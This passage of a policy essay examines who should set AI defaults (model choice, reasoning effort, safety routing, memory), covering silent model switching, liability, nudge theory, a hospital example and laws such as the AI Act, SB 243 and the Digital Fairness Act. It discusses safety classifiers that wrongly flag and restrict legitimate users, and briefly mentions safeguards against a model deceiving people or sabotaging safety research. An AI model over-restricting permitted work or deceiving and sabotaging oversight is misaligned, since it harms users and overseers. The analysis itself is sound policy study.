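An appeal needs a reviewer with the power to correct the mistake. In Codex, users could regain access by verifying their identity, but this meant that wrongly flagged people had to prove who they were to fix OpenAI's mistake. A better process would let them challenge the flag itself and, unless the risk was serious, use the original model during the review.

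Statistics and assessors can help reveal failures that no single user can see. Useful statistics would include the share of flags that turned out to be wrong, broken down by type of customer. Companies can choose flattering definitions, so an assessor with access to the system should check the figures. Anthropic's external evaluators already test versions of its models with and without some safety training. Similar tests could cover classifiers and routers after release, which would suit safeguards whose details the company has good reason to keep private.

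### Who could be liable?

A hidden switch could lead to a claim that the company misled its customers or a claim that a defective product injured somebody, and the two claims require different evidence.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct in business even when it is unintentional. Lex, a user, argues that OpenAI's silent switching could be deceptive under Australian law because subscribers received a different product from the one they had selected, but this is an allegation and not a court's finding.

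The model picker is the best evidence for such a claim because it let people choose a model by name. OpenAI could reply that it had announced the routing and that the switch protected vulnerable people. A court might then ask whether an ordinary subscriber would have understood from the announcement that ChatGPT could override the picker. Codex subscribers could similarly argue that they paid for a newer model and got an older one, although they may get little compensation for a few days of slower work.

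A claim over Fable 5 would be harder to win because Anthropic described the safeguard in its system card on the day of release, and its terms banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The most sympathetic claimant would be a customer who obeyed the terms, was flagged by mistake and paid for answers that Anthropic weakened.

Resellers that advertise one model and serve another have the weakest defence, but they may be hard to sue. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs, and that four services had already closed. A statistical test suggesting that a reseller had swapped models would also need support from other evidence, such as the reseller's bills from its own suppliers.

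The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and a person who suffers physical or psychological injury doesn't have to prove negligence. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Both the developer of a model and a company that builds it into its own product could be liable, so a customer harmed by the pharmacy's chatbot might have a claim against either. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A company that kept no record of which model answered would find it hard to defend itself.

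The injured person may still have to show that the switch made a difference. Suppose the replacement model gives a harmful answer to 6% of questions like theirs and the model they chose does so for 2%. Then roughly two thirds of the replacement's harmful answers would not have happened without the switch, which would meet the common civil standard of "more likely than not". If the chosen model's rate were 4%, the share would be only a third. Measuring these rates requires access to both models, and companies often retire old ones within months.

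Regulators could also act on what companies say about their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model at the centre of the February rerouting. The accusation concerned safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, not the treatment of flagged users. OpenAI disputes the group's reading of its safety framework but admits that the wording is ambiguous. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so it might apply to a company that promised one routing safeguard in its framework and then used a different one without saying so.

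## Who should set the defaults?

A court can decide who pays for a harmful answer only after someone has chosen the model, effort level and safeguards used to produce it. Governments could set some of these defaults by law, but for now private parties set them: the developer, the deployer, the workspace administrator and the user.

Four questions help decide who should control a setting: what each party knows about the risk, what it gains or loses from the setting, whether the people affected can contest the setting, and whether the party bears the harm.

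| Who sets it | Knowledge of the risk | Gain or loss | Can those affected contest it? | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has test results and data on many users, but rarely knows why someone is asking | Pays for computing, and loses users who dislike delays | They can complain or leave, if they notice | Lawsuits and lost reputation |
| Deployer | Knows its customers and the task | Pays for the model, and wants to keep customers | Customers can complain, but may not know the settings | Lawsuits and lost customers |
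| Workspace administrator | Knows what staff do, but seldom measures the model's errors | Often answers for the budget | Staff can ask for a change, but outsiders usually can't | Little, personally |
| User | Knows the purpose and what a mistake would cost, but not how often each model fails | Wants a good answer soon | The user decides | Most of the harm to themselves, little of the harm to others |

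Users have the strongest reason to choose well, but they don't know the models' error rates. For example, a ChatGPT subscriber could hardly have known that in October 2025 the fast model had begun to outperform the reasoning model on mental health. OpenAI, however, can't tell whether someone asking about a dose is solving a crossword or caring for a sick child.

### The cafeteria argument

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could put the food that is best for them first, choose the order at random, try to make them as fat as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. Hardly anyone would defend the random order or the harmful one. It may be impossible to give people what they would choose on their own, respectful as that sounds,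 because their choices depend partly on the order.

AI companies have to set a default, because some model has to answer a user who has selected nothing. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that whoever sets a default should use it to make people better off, and should let them easily choose something else. They call this *libertarian paternalism*.

This leaves open which default makes people better off. Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, proposes the option most people would choose with adequate information, adjusted for how strongly they feel. If 55% of informed users slightly preferred fast answers and the other 45% badly needed careful ones, the careful default would be better. He also treats opt-outs as evidence. If 2% of people leave one default and 50% leave another, the first is probably better.

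With AI settings, opt-outs are weaker evidence of what users prefer, because many users never reconsider a default and can't see the errors it causes. A company could learn more by giving a random sample of users both settings for two weeks, showing them the mistakes experts found, and then asking which setting they want to keep.

Sunstein expects competition to drive out most bad defaults, but less so when customers don't notice the feature. That exception fits reasoning effort well, since wrong answers are easy to miss. A bad default may also hurt some people more than others. He cites a British savings plan whose default contribution, 12% of pay, was so high that most employees opted out of that rate. About a quarter were still paying it a year later, and people on lower incomes were more likely to be among them.

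### Whose idea of welfare?

The philosopher Mark White (2013), in *The richness of personal interests*, objects that policymakers cannot know a stranger's interests well enough to say that the stranger has chosen badly. In his view, they rely instead on their own idea of those interests, usually something simple such as health or wealth. Automatic pension enrolment is considered a success because more people enrol, but for White, higher enrolment shows only that the default changed behaviour, not that it served the employees' own ends.

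Most Claude Code users kept medium effort when Anthropic made it the default, but this is little evidence of whether it was good for them. Their later approval may not settle the question either. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* (Lemken, 2021), a review of 61 studies, points out that long exposure to a default can change what people like. This may have happened to GPT-4o's supporters.

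White's objection is a weak argument against setting defaults at all, because a fast default also rests on somebody's view that speed matters more than accuracy. The objection is stronger when people can't opt out. Subscribers couldn't turn off ChatGPT's 2025 safety routing, so it wasn't libertarian paternalism in Sunstein and Thaler's sense.

Overriding people for their own good can still be right. Sunstein and Thaler cite the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who would allow it when a person's judgement is impaired, the intervention is temporary and reversible, and it prevents a serious and irreversible harm. Switching models for one message from someone planning suicide could meet all three conditions. Switching because a user wrote "That's amazing, Nexus" to a chatbot persona would meet only the second. Whether automatic switching is justified therefore depends largely on how often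 the classifier is wrong, which OpenAI knows better than anyone outside it.

### Making everyone choose

Active choice spares the company from guessing what users want. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a large American financial firm that had used active choice by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan, and about 95% returned it. The firm then switched to a telephone system in which employees who did nothing were not enrolled.

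Three months after hiring, the enrollment rate was 28 percentage points higher under the form than under the telephone system. Employees who had to phone took about 30 months to reach a similar pattern of saving. The switch from paper to telephone may explain part of the gap, but the firm made the plan more attractive at the same time, which should have narrowed it. The firm still had a default, because it quietly treated an unreturned form as a refusal.

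Carroll and colleagues then modelled when a planner should make people choose. Requiring a choice works best when people's needs differ widely and they tend to put decisions off, whereas a default works better when people know less than the planner. An employer could therefore make staff choose how much to save, which they understand fairly well, but choose the investment fund for them. An AI company could similarly ask users how long they are willing to wait and how much a mistake would matter, then pick the model itself.

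Sunstein reduces the comparison to two costs:

total cost = cost of deciding + cost of wrong settings

Suppose that 300 of a chatbot's 1,000 users need more reasoning than the fast default gives them, that 240 of them never change it, and that each of the 240 loses ten minutes a month to errors. Together they lose 2,400 minutes a month. Asking all 1,000 users once to choose a setting would take a minute each, or 1,000 minutes. If 50 people still ended up with the wrong setting, the total would be 1,500 minutes in the first month and 500 in each month after that.

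The result reverses if users can't judge what they need. If they make 300 wrong choices, users lose 4,000 minutes under active choice in the first month and 3,000 in each later month. Asking before every message would be worse, because the 1,000 users would spend more than 8,000 minutes a month just answering, assuming five seconds per answer and 100 messages each.

Some people would also rather not choose. In a later article, Sunstein argues that forcing them to choose is a kind of paternalism, and he suggests "simplified active choosing", which asks people to choose but lets them take a default instead. A chatbot could do this with a screen offering three buttons labelled "fast", "careful" and "decide for me".

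Active choice may also change less than its supporters hope. In the studies Lemken reviewed that tested all three designs, people who had to choose tended to behave more like those given the unwanted default than those given the desired one. The organ donation experiment had the opposite result, but the search-engine experiment fits Lemken's pattern, because hardly anyone picked Bing before trying it. Users who have never seen what a higher effort level does for their own questions might pick the name they recognise.

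### Defaults that fit the person

A personalised default depends on what the setter knows about each person. Sunstein thinks it can offer nearly all the benefits of active choice without the effort, if it is accurate, people can opt out, and the setter is trustworthy. A router already adjusts to each request, and it could also adjust to the person. For example, it could select longer reasoning for a question about medicines if the user mentioned kidney disease last month.

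Carroll and colleagues note that an employer can see an employee's age and pay but not everything else that affects how much the employee should save, so a default tailored to age and pay can still be wrong. Similarly, a chat history shows what somebody used to ask, but it may be a poor guide to what depends on today's answer. Sunstein adds that people learn nothing about a choice that software makes for them.

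| Setting | One default for everybody | Active choice | Personalised default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Suits beginners, if the developer has good data on errors | Suits people who know what a mistake would cost them | Works if software can recognise when an answer matters |
| Safety routing | Suits dangers to other people | Could let adults decide in advance what happens if they seem distressed | Could spare verified professionals from false positives |
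| Memory and data | A private default protects people who never open the menu | Suits a question that people can understand and answer differently | Circular, because the company needs the data first |

For memory and data, it is probably best to ask people when they sign up and to store nothing if they skip the question. Sunstein expects many people to ignore the question however a company puts it, so the default decides whether their information stays private (opt-in) or is shared (opt-out).

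The wording of the choice also needs watching, because companies can undermine a protective default that costs them money. A 2010 American rule stopped banks from charging overdraft fees unless customers had agreed to them. One bank then asked customers to choose between keeping their account "working the same", with the fees, and changing it to remove the overdraft service. An AI company that wants conversations for training could easily describe sharing them as keeping ChatGPT or Claude working normally.

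### How companies divide control now

Workspace administrators can change what an automatic setting does. According to a mid-2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, organisations on flexible pricing, where usage consumes credits, could set Auto to send hard questions to Thinking mini, which used no credits, instead of the full Thinking model. Members could still select Thinking themselves if the workspace allowed it, but OpenAI's instructions don't mention any notice to members about the change.

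That gives the administrator a financial reason to choose the smaller model and gives staff little chance to object. The redirect wasn't necessarily unsafe, since GPT-5 Thinking Mini had guessed less often than the full model. An administrator could also withdraw access to a model, in which case messages in existing chats failed with "Access denied". This is more disruptive than a redirect but easier to contest.

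Individual Claude users can turn off automatic switching but not the checks that trigger it. They can also report a mistaken block, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says these reports help the company narrow the safeguards.

Many people want something between full control and none. In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, the programmer Eisele (2026) welcomes routing for routine choices but asks for a way to step in when an investigation gets stuck. A cheap model stops saving money when the user has to keep correcting it, and the user is the first to notice.

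OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, divides control differently. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), in the version of 29 October 2026 OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

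In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes three levels of rules. Root-level rules appear only in the Spec itself, and users can't change them. Users can override user-level principles by saying so. Guidelines are weaker still, and the context of a conversation can be enough to override them.

The Spec comes close to White's objection when it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March, similarly argues against training models to obey only the instructions that OpenAI thinks are good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality for everyone.

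The October version also has guidance on memory, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) calls the most interesting part for teams. Under this guidance, the model should use past conversations to help it understand a request, without overriding the details of that request or exposing private information. So a user who once asked for quick answers can still ask for a careful one.

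OpenAI stresses human intent and oversight in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. The document also concerns how a model behaves once it is answering. OpenAI can teach GPT not to replace a user's judgement and still decide, through product design, which version of GPT that user gets.

### When other people bear the risk

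Users can accept risks to themselves, such as a mistake in a quick answer about their own holiday, but they can't consent on behalf of the people who might be infected by a pathogen they asked for help growing. Sunstein argues that there is a strong case for imposing an option with no opt-out if it prevents serious harm to others. White agrees that his main objection doesn't apply when the aim is to benefit other people, although he still sees a question about manipulation.

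This supports Anthropic's refusal to let users turn off its checks on virology questions. Routing for distress, however, mainly protects the user, which leaves more room for choice. An adult could decide in advance whether a worrying message should trigger a different model, a helpline number or a pause.

The distinction is open to abuse, because almost any private choice affects somebody else a little. White cites governments that justify health nudges by the cost of public health care. An AI company could present a restriction as public protection when its main effect is to hold back competitors, as critics suspected of Fable 5's hidden safeguard. A company that removes an opt-out should therefore explain who would otherwise be harmed, how badly and how often.

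Smaller risks to others don't need a ban. Sunstein and Thaler use the term *libertarian benevolence* for defaults that protect vulnerable third parties but leave people free to choose. An example would be an AI agent that asks before deleting files shared with colleagues. In October, OpenAI moved the Spec's principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now override it, even though the colleagues whose files an agent deletes didn't give the instruction. Mowshowitz regretted the change but noted Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

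### A hospital's clinical assistant

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an AI assistant, built on a commercial model, to answer questions about doses and drug interactions. The hospital is the deployer, its IT manager is the administrator, and the doctors are the users. The patients have none of these roles but bear most of the risk.

Doctors ask 200 dose questions a day. The fast setting gets 3% wrong, while the reasoning setting gets 1% wrong but takes 30 seconds longer per question. Making reasoning the default would prevent four wrong answers a day and add 100 minutes of waiting in total. A smaller reasoning model that got 2% wrong would cost less but prevent only two of those four errors.

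Developers, hospitals and doctors each know different things that matter when choosing a default. The developer may know the average error rates, but not that a particular hospital treats many newborn babies, whose doses are easy to get wrong. The hospital's pharmacists do know this, and they can test each setting on past cases. A doctor knows the patient's kidney function but can't measure a 2-point difference in error rates from a few answers.

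The hospital as a whole has more reason than its IT manager or doctors to weigh savings against injuries, because it pays for both the software and the injuries. The IT manager sees the saving from a smaller model on the next bill, while the harm from a wrong dose appears in another department's records, if at all. Doctors save 30 seconds per question with the fast setting.

**Contestability.** Doctors can complain to the hospital, but patients may not know that a doctor consulted the assistant, let alone at what effort level. The hospital would have to tell them and give them a way to raise concerns.

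**Harm.** A wrong dose injures the patient. The hospital may owe compensation and the doctor may face an investigation, but the IT manager will probably not have to pay or be investigated.

The hospital is best placed to set this default, as long as it gives the decision to the people responsible for patient safety. They should set a minimum effort level for dose questions, and the IT manager should need their approval before redirecting anything to a cheaper model. Doctors could raise the effort but not lower it, because the patient would bear the risk. The assistant should also keep no memory between patients, because a doctor can't waive a patient's privacy and old details could distort a new answer.

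The developer should keep control of the classifiers because it sees attempts at misuse across all its customers. It should also give the hospital error rates for each setting. Before launch, the hospital should check whether questions about poisoning trigger a fallback, and test the model that would answer them. The developer may also limit the hospital's options from the start. In mid-2026, OpenAI did not offer GPT-5.5 to ChatGPT for Healthcare workspaces, so their administrators could not have made it the default.

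A minimum effort level needs an exception for emergencies. During a cardiac arrest, a 30-second wait could do more harm than the extra reasoning prevents, so doctors would need something faster, such as a list of emergency doses that pharmacists have already checked.

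## Should the law regulate AI defaults?

A hospital has pharmacists who can test an AI assistant's settings before doctors rely on them, but someone using a free chatbot at home has no such help. Lawmakers could regulate defaults on that person's behalf. They have already set some defaults in digital products, mainly to protect children and personal data. But none of the main European, British or Californian laws sets a chatbot's default model or reasoning effort, or requires a notice when a router switches models.

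### Laws that already fix a default

Since 2018, Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has required companies to process by default only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data a company collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. A company whose chatbot remembers earlier conversations would therefore have to explain why it needed to store all of them by default.

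Britain's children's code, which the country's privacy regulator enforces, covers online services that under-18s are likely to use. Companies must set privacy settings to high by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. They also may not nudge children into turning the protections off.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is weaker on defaults. Article 25 forbids online platforms to deceive or manipulate users through the design of their interfaces. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one way of ordering recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user, but they can still make the profiled version the default. The DSA defines platforms mainly as services that spread users' content to the public, so an ordinary chat with an AI model probably falls outside both articles.

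### The AI Act: oversight later, transparency now

The EU's AI Act imposes two relevant duties. One concerns human oversight of high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, override its output and stop it. The supplier must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

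Article 14 doesn't mention effort levels and leaves the choice of default to the companies involved, though an employer could argue that its staff need error rates for each level to understand a system's limits. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the focus on suppliers for neglecting design and context as causes of the bias, and points to difficulties in enforcing a duty about awareness. Such a duty may also have little effect, since people in the experiments on disclaimers who read that an AI could make mistakes often decided much as they would have without the warning.

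The oversight duty doesn't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law postponing most of the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard.

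The European Commission's *Article 50* requires a company to design its chatbot so that people know by the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This transparency duty has applied since 2 August 2026. If the chatbot later moves a user from a strong model to a weak one, the original notice is still true, so the duty does not require the company to disclose the switch.

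That duty is narrow, given its purpose. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice should help people make informed decisions and adjust how much they trust the content. Someone asking ChatGPT about two medicines already knows that it is an AI system. The model's name and its error rate on such questions would help them much more.

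### California's rules for companion chatbots

California regulates chatbots more directly, mainly to protect children. Its law SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd explain in *SB 243* that these are systems that can meet a user's social needs, for instance through a relationship that lasts over many conversations. The law exempts several common kinds of chatbot, including some that perform only certain tasks.

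SB 243 requires one default, a reminder to take a break for users whom the operator knows to be minors. Under the enacted wording in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the reminder must appear "by default" at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Operators must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report the number of these referrals to the state each year, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

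A second law, SB 1119, goes further by limiting how long minors can use chatbots and requiring safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must alert the parents. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT advised him on how to do it.

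These laws could lead a company to send a distressed teenager's message to a different model, but they regulate outcomes rather than the choice of model. SB 243 would apply equally to a fast model and a reasoning model.

Federal rules on AI defaults look unlikely for now. Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 despite White House pressure to leave AI alone (CTV News). President Trump has since become a little more open to rules. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that he didn't mind guardrails if they left the United States close to or ahead of China. But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

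### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The most relevant new proposal is the EU's Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission announced on 11 November 2026 in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and its rules would apply only 12 months after the act entered into force.

Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA but covers every business that sells to consumers through an online interface. An AI company therefore couldn't avoid the ban by arguing that its chatbot isn't a platform.

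The draft also clarifies that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision, which Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The clarification could matter when a company switches models without telling users. Suppose a subscriber keeps using a service because the menu names a strong model, while a cheaper one writes many of the answers. A regulator could argue that the menu distorted the subscriber's decision to continue. The regulator would have a much weaker case against an openly labeled fast default, even if that default often gets questions about medicines wrong.

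The draft also broadens the definition of vulnerable consumers. Existing law mentions infirmity, age and credulity, and the draft adds misfortunes or circumstances grave enough to impair someone's judgement, which might include a first episode of psychosis. That could help a regulator challenge a design that exploits people in that state, though offering a model that merely handles their messages badly may not count as an unfair commercial practice.

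The proposal is more cautious about features that hold people's attention. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the article mostly requires an off switch. The Commission had considered turning these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. These respondents had chosen to take part and already favoured action, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

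The Commission was willing to mandate a default for children. Its proposal would require games and other products aimed at minors to keep virtual currencies switched off until a parent approves them. Both this proposal and a separate one, the KIDS Act, address addictive design. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), they are the first EU legislative texts to use that term in their operative provisions.

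The table shows how far each law or proposal reaches.

| Law or proposal | Rule closest to an AI default | Status in December 2026 | Effect on model, effort or routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 25 | Process only necessary personal data by default | In force | Limits the data a model receives or stores |
| UK children's code | High privacy by default for under-18s | In force | Same |
| DSA, Articles 25 and 38 | No manipulative platform design; one option without profiling on the largest platforms | In force | Probably none in ordinary chats |
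| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | May require information about a model's limits |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people they are dealing with AI | In force | No duty to name the model or announce a switch |
| California SB 243 | Break reminders by default for known minors | In force | None |
| California SB 1119 | Time limits for minors and alerts to parents | Signed in September | No rule on which model answers |
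| Digital Fairness Act | No manipulative interfaces; off switch for addictive features | Proposed | Could reach a misleading model menu |

A company could follow every rule in the table and still move all its free users to a less accurate model overnight. General consumer law might help users if the company had misled them about the change, but not if it had made a poor choice and disclosed the change in its release notes.

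### What happened when regulators changed a default

American banks have shown how a company can undo a default it dislikes. Since 2010, a federal rule has prevented them from charging a fee when a cash withdrawal or one-off card payment overdraws an account, unless the customer has opted in. In *When Nudges Fail*, law professor Lauren Willis (2013) describes how the banks persuaded customers to give up this protection. A small group of customers who often overdrew their accounts paid most of the fees, so the banks had reason to concentrate on them. Many of these customers opted in, although they had the most to lose.

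Pension enrolment had worked so well partly because employers were content to let staff keep the default. But the banks wanted customers to leave the default, and they controlled the wording, the timing and how often they asked them to switch.

An AI company would be in a similar position if the law required a slower and more expensive default. It could show a button offering faster answers every time somebody waited. Suppose that 2% of the remaining users accept each time they see it. After 30 prompts, the share who have left the protective default is:

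1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

The calculation assumes that nobody switches back and that people don't learn to ignore the button. The Digital Fairness Act would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, but someone who kept a default may not have made one. To protect a default, the ban would have to cover people who never changed the setting.

Choice screens are another way to weaken a company's control of the default. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required companies such as Apple and Google to ask users to pick a browser or search engine from a list. Several small browser makers reported large increases in new users, but from a low base. A browser that grows from 0.5% to 1% of the market doubles its share but takes only half a percentage point from its rivals.

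Earlier choice screens on Android phones give a clearer test. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) estimate in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* that the European remedy lowered Google's share of searches by less than one percentage point, while a similar order in Russia lowered it by more than ten points. Russians already knew a strong local search engine, Yandex, whereas few Europeans had a favourite alternative to Google.

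The search-engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues fits this pattern. Asking new chatbot users to choose between "fast" and "careful" could fail for the same reason, unless the regulator required that users try both settings first.

### The case for a rule, and the objections to it

Supporters of regulation start from the fact that companies know more about their products than users do. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that business models that depend on engagement predictably lead to manipulative and addictive design, and that unequal information and power make such design easier. The knowledge gap is at least as wide for AI defaults, since users rarely know the error rate of any setting.

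Competition for customers is strong among AI companies and could correct some of this. A reviewer who published the error rates of every free plan might change more defaults than a regulator could. But users notice delays sooner than errors, so more competition could make defaults faster without making them more accurate. This is a good reason to require companies to publish error rates, but a weaker reason to let officials choose the model.

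Safety can also raise costs for the company that chooses the default. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues that companies funded by advertising or data sales have strong incentives to make services addictive and manipulative. On a free or flat-rate plan, a company also has an incentive to limit reasoning, because every extra second costs it money and brings in no direct revenue. Careful answers might still pay for themselves by avoiding lawsuits or keeping customers, but only if people can trace the harm to the setting.

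Someone has to pay for the extra computing, however. Suppose a free plan's daily budget covers either 900 fast answers, of which 3% are wrong, or 300 careful answers, of which 1% are wrong. A law requiring careful answers would cut the number of wrong answers from 27 to 3, but it would also cut the number of right answers from 873 to 297, because 600 questions would go unanswered. Some of the people turned away would find a reliable website, but others would go without help or use a worse chatbot from a company the law doesn't cover.

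A narrower rule would reduce the number of questions much less. If only medical questions needed the careful setting, and they were a tenth of the total, the same budget would cover 750 questions, provided the software could identify the medical ones.

The argument for regulating defaults is simpler when third parties bear the risk, because the user and the company may not have to pay for all the harm. But officials are poorly placed to choose the safeguard, because companies have the classifiers, the flagged requests and the error rates. Even specialists can be slow to turn a broad duty into technical detail, as the missed deadlines for AI Act standards show. A regulator could require companies to control a risk without specifying which model should answer. It could then send assessors to check that they had done so.

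Free users have a claim to special protection because they can't always choose a safer model. When Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT in August 2025, the free version handled messages showing signs of psychosis worse than the paid default did. A law could set the same minimum safety standard for both plans and still allow the paid model to write better code.

If a government had responded to OpenAI's September 2025 announcement by ordering companies to send every conversation with signs of psychosis to a reasoning model, the rule might have made things worse. Within weeks, the October update put GPT-5's fast model ahead of the reasoning model in OpenAI's mental health test. In 1,000 conversations like those in the test, the reasoning model would have broken OpenAI's policy about 534 times, compared with 56 for the fast model.

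Laws change more slowly than AI defaults. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its last rules will start to apply in 2028. Claude Code's default effort changed three times in under three months. The Digital Fairness Act's partial answer is to let the Commission update the Act's list of banned designs without a new law. Sibony and colleagues support this power and want it to cover the whole list of unfair practices, not only the digital ones. But a post on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over how far the Commission can extend outright bans this way, because EU treaties reserve the essential parts of a law for the legislature.

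Critics also doubt that Europe needs more rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act already regulates too much and that this year's amendments only provided more time. According to an article summarised in PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), existing laws already cover many of the practices, at least in part. The European Policy Centre replies that enforcement under those laws is too slow and complicated. Both can be right, because a general ban on unfair practices may technically cover a hidden model switch yet leave a regulator arguing for years about whether the switch affected anyone's decisions.

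Costly rules can also have side effects. The Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including lost time, but the estimate covers areas ranging from subscriptions to influencer marketing, so it can't show how much a rule on AI defaults would help. In California, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed a companion law on social media because its definition of "addictive features" was so broad that it would in effect ban under-16s. An AI company facing a large penalty for a teenager's bad experience might likewise close its service to teenagers. OpenAI supported SB 1119, which suggests that a large company finds those rules workable, but a small one might not.

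### Four designs, and how a company could defeat them

Whether the law should regulate AI defaults depends a good deal on how it would do so. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What the company would have to do | How it could defeat the rule | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and change notices | Name the model that answers and announce changes to the default | Bury notices, send too many, or weaken answers without changing the model | Notices in the chat itself, only for changes that matter |
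| Protective defaults for minors | Set time limits, privacy and alerts on the safe side | Avoid learning users' ages, or market the product as a tool | Age rules that apply to likely users, not only known ones |
| A duty to test and justify defaults | Compare the options, publish the results and explain the choice | Choose easy tests or report only averages | Independent questions and results for vulnerable groups |
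| Mandated settings | Use the model, effort level or prompt that the law specifies | Press users to leave it, or keep a label and change what it means | Limits on prompts, and a definition based on results |

#### Disclosure and change notices

A disclosure rule would require companies to adopt the remedies that they can already adopt voluntarily. Complying would cost companies little, and people who care about a setting could act when it changes. A good notice would state the old and new defaults, the date of the change, and the difference in error rates on important questions. It would also include a button to keep the old model if it is still available.

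Domínguez de Olazábal describes how companies made cookie consent banners hard to get through, and how people's annoyance then became an argument against privacy law itself. AI companies release new models so often that a notice for each change could have the same result. A rule could limit notices to changes that raise the error rate by a set amount, but the company would then have to measure error rates before and after each change. Disclosure alone also does little for people who never read it, including many of those who keep the default.

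#### Protective defaults for minors

This design has the most political support, and California already uses it. According to a spring 2026 committee analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 1119 had default settings that only a parent could change, including limits on time and notifications. The parent-only restriction addresses a weakness in SB 243, whose phrase "by default" could allow a setting that turns off the break reminders.

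SB 243's extra protections apply only to users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, so a company has fewer duties if it asks users less about their age. The Digital Fairness Act has a similar gap in its rules on targeted advertising, which apply only where a trader is reasonably certain that someone is a minor and don't require it to collect more data to find out. Requiring age checks would close these gaps but would make adults identify themselves too. As a compromise, the British code covers services that children are likely to use.

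A company could also try to keep its product outside the scope of SB 243, which covers chatbots that meet social needs and exempts some that perform only certain tasks. But a student can start confiding in a homework assistant within a few weeks. A child who chats for two hours after school and two more at bedtime may never reach three continuous hours, depending on how the operator counts a break.

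#### A duty to test and justify defaults

Under this design, the company would still choose the default but would have to defend its choice with evidence. Before changing the default, it would test the old and new settings on the same questions, report the results for groups at particular risk, and explain its choice. Under such a duty, users would have seen Anthropic's test results when it lowered Claude Code's effort in March 2026, instead of in a report after weeks of complaints.

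The testing is affordable for common errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual level of statistical significance, a company needs roughly this many questions for each setting:

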